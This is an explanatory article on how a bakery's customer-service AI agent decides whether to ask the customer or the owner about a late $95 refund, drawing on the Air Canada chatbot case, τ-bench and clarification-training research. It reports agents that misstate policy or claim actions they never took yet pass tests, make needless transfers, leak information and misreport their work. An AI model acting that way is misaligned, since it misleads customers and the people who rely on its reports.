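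The refund case needs a different test design because it has no single right answer. The test could give the agent the same late request under several simulated owners, one who forgives regular customers, one who never makes exceptions to the deadline and one who hasn't decided. Each owner would have a different record of past refunds. The agent would score well by following the record where it is clear and asking where it isn't. For the undecided owner, the test could check that the agent offers her the real choices, including store credit, without steering her toward one.

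A simulated test can also be large enough to check whether an agent meets the 99.8% threshold for the invoice, which takes roughly 1,400 payments. A bakery can't test that many, but a developer could run the thief version that many times in a day, varying the suppliers, amounts and wording so that the agent can't pass by memorizing one case.

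## Customer messages: whether to ask the customer or the owner

The agent should ask the customer what they bought, what was wrong with it and why they wrote late, because the owner would have to guess what was wrong with the cake. Whether to make an exception for the late refund is the owner's decision, so the agent should ask her, since the customer would probably say yes.

The agent also answers customers on the bakery's behalf when the owner isn't reading the messages, so a careless reply can commit her to something before she knows about the request.

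### What Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline

In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. The chatbot replied that people who had already traveled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page where the airline ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two flights, applied for the lower fare within a week, and spent months trying to get a partial refund.

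In the small-claims case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages and the rest was interest and fees. The tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, which means that a business carelessly gave misleading information and a customer reasonably relied on it and lost money.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. It also found that Moffatt didn't have to check the chatbot's answer against the linked page, because a customer has no reason to know which part of a website is accurate. Business Law Today treats the case as a reminder that companies remain liable for what their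 AI tools do, though it notes that this was not a court decision.

Moffatt's claim depended on having relied on the answer, and the tribunal accepted that Moffatt wouldn't have flown at the last minute for the full fare. On that reasoning, the bakery may risk more if its agent misstates the refund rules before a sale than if it wrongly promises a refund for a cake the customer has already bought. Even in the second case, the owner would have to pay $95 or break a promise made in her name.

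The chatbot didn't need to ask anyone, because the correct rule was already on the airline's website. An agent should look up the written rule first and ask the owner only about what the rule leaves open.

### How τ-bench tests a customer service agent

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test of this kind of work. The agent receives a written policy, a set of tools and a database of customers and orders. A language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent can't see. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items. If only the return or the exchange is possible, the customer prefers whichever saves more money.

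The original version has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. In both, the policy requires the agent to describe any change to an order or booking and get an explicit yes from the customer before making it. The agent must transfer the customer to a human if, and only if, its tools and rules don't let it handle the request.

When the conversation ends, a program checks that the database matches the one correct result and that the agent's messages contain any facts the customer needed, such as the amount of a refund. The agent passes only if both are right. Yao and colleagues also report how often an agent passes the same task on every one of several attempts, which matters to a business that handles the same request every week. In 2024, GPT-4o passed about 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt, but its rate for passing all eight of eight attempts was below 25%.

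Newer models do better but still struggle with difficult customers. Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on the successor, τ³-bench, in *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints*. They searched for simulated customer behavior that made the agent fail but left the task solvable. With these customers, GPT-5.4's average score fell from 78.4% to 71.6% on shop tasks, from 86.7% to 76.7% on airline tasks and from 81.5% to 56.2% on telecom tasks.

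### What the score leaves out

If a customer asks for a refund that the policy forbids, the database should stay unchanged, so an agent can pass the task without helping anyone. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that did nothing would pass 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks. Transferring the customer to a human doesn't change the database either, so a clear refusal, a needless transfer and silence all get the same score when no change is the right result and the customer doesn't need to be told a particular fact.

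An agent can also pass without asking a question it should have asked. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could break the policy by returning an item without the customer's confirmation and still pass. For *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) had GPT-5 review the full conversations of three models on τ-bench. Depending on the model and the type of task, between 27% and 78% of the passes included a violation, such as misstating the policy or claiming an action the agent hadn't taken. An agent could therefore misstate a policy to a customer, as Air Canada's chatbot did, and still pass as long as it left the database in the right state.

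Nobody plays the owner in τ-bench. The policy and the customer's wishes together determine one correct result, and transferring the customer to a human ends the agent's part without a reply from that human. The test therefore can't show whether the agent would ask the owner a good question, give her the relevant facts or act correctly on her answer.

*PersonaChatBench* (2026), which takes a stricter view of transfers, found that agents made too many. In one task, a company had removed a customer's service by mistake. The agent confirmed the error and restored the service, and the policy then said to close the case. When the customer asked the reason for the outcome, 17 models passed the case to a manager. At the bakery, a customer who asks why a refund took three days needs an honest account of what the agent knows, which may be very little. The agent needs to take the question to the owner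 only if she knows more and the customer still wants an explanation.

### Learning which questions help

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, added a second, smaller model to τ-bench only to ask the customer questions. After each tool result, this model reads the conversation so far. If the result suggests that an important detail is missing, the model asks one short question. Otherwise, the agent continues.

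In theory, the best question is the one expected to remove the most uncertainty about what the customer wants. Entropy is the usual measure of uncertainty:

entropy = −sum of p × ln(p), over all the possibilities

Suppose a bakery customer placed two orders last week and asks for a refund without saying which order they mean. If both are equally likely, the entropy is 0.69. Asking "Which order was it?" should reduce the entropy to zero, a gain of 0.69. The gain is zero if the agent asks "Could you tell me more?" and the customer replies "I just want my money back", as they may. When a question could get several replies, its expected gain is the entropy before the question minus the average entropy after the reply.

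Real requests have too many possible meanings to list, so Deng and colleagues use a shortcut that works only in training, where they know the customer's full instructions. They measure how strongly the model expects the text of those instructions before and after the reply:

reward = average log-probability after the reply − average log-probability before the question

The average is over tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model predicts one at a time. In the paper's example, a customer wants to exchange sneakers and pay with a particular gift card. Asking whether the customer still wants the gray leather pair lowers the average from −3.26 to −3.32, so the question scores −0.05. Asking how the customer wants to pay gets the gift card number and raises the average to −2.62, for a score of 0.65. This is equivalent to raising the typical probability of each token from 3.8% to 7.3%.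 Asking nothing scores zero, so a question is worth asking only if it raises the average.

The researchers trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters, very small by current standards, on 2,676 moments from shop conversations. At each moment, the model wrote several possible questions and a simulated customer answered them. Training then made the model more likely to ask questions that earned above-average rewards. At first, the model learned to ask vague questions, such as whether there was anything else, because the simulated customer revealed the next detail in response. The researchers replaced this customer with one that gives information only in answer to a specific question.

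They then tested the trained model with five different agents.

| Who asks the extra questions | Shop tasks passed | Airline tasks passed | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.8% | 24.5% | 0 |
| A larger model without this training | 21.9% | 24.0% | 2.6 |
| The trained model | 24.2% | 29.9% | 1.2 |

Deng and colleagues report an average gain of 3.7 percentage points, although the figures in the table give 3.4. The model was trained only on shop conversations, so the larger gain on airline tasks suggests that what it learned applies beyond shops. But there are only 50 airline tasks, so a gain of 5.4 points amounts to fewer than three tasks. The agents were also much weaker than GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.4 may leave fewer details for a question-asker to find.

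The trigger comes too late for some actions. In one case, a customer wanted a cabin upgrade for up to $600 but didn't say whether that limit covered the upgrade or the whole trip. The second model asked only after the agent had bought the upgrade. The price fit the budget, so the result looked correct. Asking after a tool call works when the tool only looks up an order, but the agent needs to ask before it issues a refund.

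The reward also measures the wrong person's wishes in the case of the bakery's refund. It depends on how well the model knows what the customer wants, and the customer has already said that they want $95 back. The model would get almost no reward for asking the owner, even though she decides whether to give the refund.

### Credit for a useful reply and a penalty for a needless question

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) proposes a training method, CIGAsk, that separately rewards recognizing when to ask and asking a question that gets a useful reply. The method was tested on questions about documents and financial tables. In one example, the user asked "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?" about a table with figures for both 2018 and 2019. A standard model asked for "more context", got no useful information and gave a wrong total. The trained model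 asked which period the user meant and then gave the right figure.

For the first skill, a separate copy of the model estimates the probability of the correct answer twice, once with the user's reply and once with the reply removed:

information gain = ln(probability with the reply) − ln(probability without it)

The researchers keep this copy fixed throughout training. When they let the model under training do the scoring, its answers got much worse because the scoring standard changed with the model. They limit the gain to between −0.5 and 2 and multiply it by 0.3. Unlike Ask-F1, this measure gives more credit to replies that make the correct answer much more likely.

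For the second skill, the model gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request and loses 0.3 for failing to ask about one or for asking about a clear request. It gets no bonus for answering a clear request directly, so it can't earn one just by never asking. The final answer earns up to 1 point for accuracy.

For the bakery customer with two orders, suppose the fixed copy gives the correct order a probability of 50% without a useful reply and 95% with one. The gain is ln(0.95/0.50), or 0.64, which becomes 0.19 after scaling.

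| What the customer wrote | What the agent does | Credit for the reply | Reward for when it asked | Final answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could mean either of two orders | Asks "Which order?" and gets it right | 0.19 | +0.30 | 1 | 1.49 |
| Could mean either of two orders | Asks "Can you tell me more?" and guesses wrong | 0 | +0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Could mean either of two orders | Guesses without asking and is wrong | 0 | −0.30 | 0 | −0.30 |
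| Names the order | Asks "Which order?" anyway | 0 | −0.30 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Names the order | Answers directly | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |

(In training, the software rescales the credit for replies separately from the other rewards, so the totals show only which behavior the method favors.)

On the financial questions, Li and colleagues compared the full method with versions that lacked one or both rewards. The accuracy score, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct answer.

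| Version | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both rewards | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 |
| No credit for useful replies | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.744 |
| No reward for when it asks | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.736 |
| Neither | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.683 |

The reward for timing mostly determined how often the model asked, and the credit for replies improved what it learned from asking. Before this stage of training, the model never asked, and its accuracy was 0.581.

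The full method still asks many needless clarifying questions. Only about 16% of the requests in this dataset are ambiguous, so at the rates in the table, 100 typical requests would produce about 14 useful questions and 22 needless ones. Answering a needless question may mildly annoy a customer, but sending all 22 to the owner would cost her $88.

CIGAsk also needs training examples that people have labeled as ambiguous or clear, with a known correct answer. "I'd like a refund for Saturday's cake, order 318" is clear, so the method would train an agent not to ask about it. The bakery's problem is that the owner's rules don't say what to do about a request that comes two days late.

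### Doubt about the request and doubt about the action

If an agent reports only that it is "60% confident", you can't tell what it is unsure about. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) has the agent report two numbers before each step. The first, request uncertainty, is 0 if the request is fully specified, 0.5 if it leaves open a choice the user probably cares about, and 1 if it lacks critical details. The second, action confidence, is how sure the agent is that its next action will help complete the task. If request uncertainty is 0.5 or more, the agent must ask for clarification, however confident it is about the action.

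This needs only different instructions, not training. Matsnev tested it with five models on simulated shopping and household tasks, half of which had details removed. He scored the decision to ask with F1, as HiL-Bench does, but counted incomplete requests instead of gaps. The average score was 0.46 for shopping and 0.68 for household tasks, compared with 0.18 and 0.39 for agents that reported a single confidence figure.

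The results varied widely between models, and GPT-5.1 asked about only around one in ten of the incomplete shopping requests. The extra instructions also seemed to distract the agents. Average task success across all the tests fell from 28.6% to 27.0%, and GPT-5.1's success on simulated websites fell from 32.1% to 19.2%. All the agents were overconfident about their actions, so an agent's high confidence in an action is a poor reason to skip asking the owner.

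In Matsnev's tests, one person makes the request and answers every question. But the bakery's agent serves both a customer who wants a refund and an owner who wants to keep customers happy and enforce a refund deadline, so it should rate their instructions separately. The customer's message about order 318 rates 0 because the request is clear. The owner's instructions rate at least 0.5 because they don't say whether the customer's happiness or the deadline matters more here.

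An agent that is unsure what a customer is requesting should ask the customer, who knows what they meant. If it understands the request but is unsure whether to grant it, it should ask the owner, because it is her money and her rule. Matsnev's action confidence doesn't fully capture this second kind of doubt, since an agent can be certain that paying $95 would satisfy the customer and still have no authority to pay it.

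Comparing entropies leads to the same choice. Suppose the agent is 95% sure that the customer wants a refund rather than a replacement cake, and thinks the owner is equally likely to refund, offer credit or decline. The entropy is 0.20 for the customer's wish and 1.10 for the owner's decision, so asking the owner can remove more than five times as much uncertainty as asking the customer. But entropy doesn't measure the money at stake, and would be the same for a $5 refund. The agent still has to decide whether the answer is worth $4 of the owner's time.

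| What is in doubt | Where the agent should look or ask |
|---|---|
| Which order the customer means | The order records, then the customer |
| What was wrong with the cake | The customer |
| What the refund deadline is | The bakery's written policy |
| Whether a late customer gets an exception | The owner, unless a standing rule covers it |
| Whether the refund has gone through | The payment service |

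### Handling the $95 refund

The agent should start with the records, which show the order, the price and the date of the request, and search for an earlier message from the customer. If the owner has accepted the standing rule suggested earlier for slightly late refunds, the agent can pay the refund without asking her. Otherwise she has to decide, even if the agent can predict her answer from her past refunds.

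Before asking the owner, the agent should ask the customer for any fact that could change the owner's decision, such as "What was wrong with the cake, and did you try to contact us before Monday?" In the earlier refund example, an explanation that cut the owner's error rate from 30% to 10% would be worth about $14. The agent shouldn't ask whether the customer would accept store credit, because the customer could reasonably take that as an offer.

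The same message can tell the customer what happens next:

"Thank you for writing about order 318. Your request reached us two days after our refund deadline, so the owner will need to decide. I'll send you an update by 5 p.m. tomorrow."

Each statement is true whatever the owner decides. The agent promises an update rather than a decision by then, because it can send an update even if she hasn't replied. It shouldn't write "I'm sure that will be fine", which may commit her to paying. It also shouldn't write that the bakery never makes exceptions, because that might be false and could drive away a customer she would have wanted to keep.

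The customer may object that the owner already agreed to the refund in the shop. Only the owner can confirm that, so the agent should add the claim to its question to her.

The owner then gets one message with everything she needs:

"A customer asked for a $95 refund on Saturday's birthday cake, two days after your deadline for refund requests. They say the filling was raspberry, but the order lists lemon. They also say they phoned on Sunday, when the shop was closed. Should I refund the $95, offer store credit or decline? I've promised them an update by 5 p.m. tomorrow."

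The message separates what the customer says from what the records show, so the owner can judge how far to believe the complaint. She may also know something the customer and the agent don't, such as that the bakery ran out of lemons on Saturday. If the customer hasn't answered the agent's question by the next morning, the agent should ask the owner anyway and tell her what is missing.

The agent should keep its conversation with the owner separate from its conversation with the customer. Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) tested three agents on 12 routine tasks, including refund requests, in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*. None handled every task both correctly and safely, and agents often finished a task while disclosing information to the wrong people. If the owner answers a refund request with "Fine, but they complain every month," the agent should tell the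 customer only that she has approved the refund.

Baek and colleagues also saw agents misreport what they had done. The agent should therefore wait for the payment service to confirm the $95 before telling the customer the money is on its way. If the owner hasn't decided by 5 p.m., the agent should send the promised update, say that she is still considering the request, and give a time for the next update.
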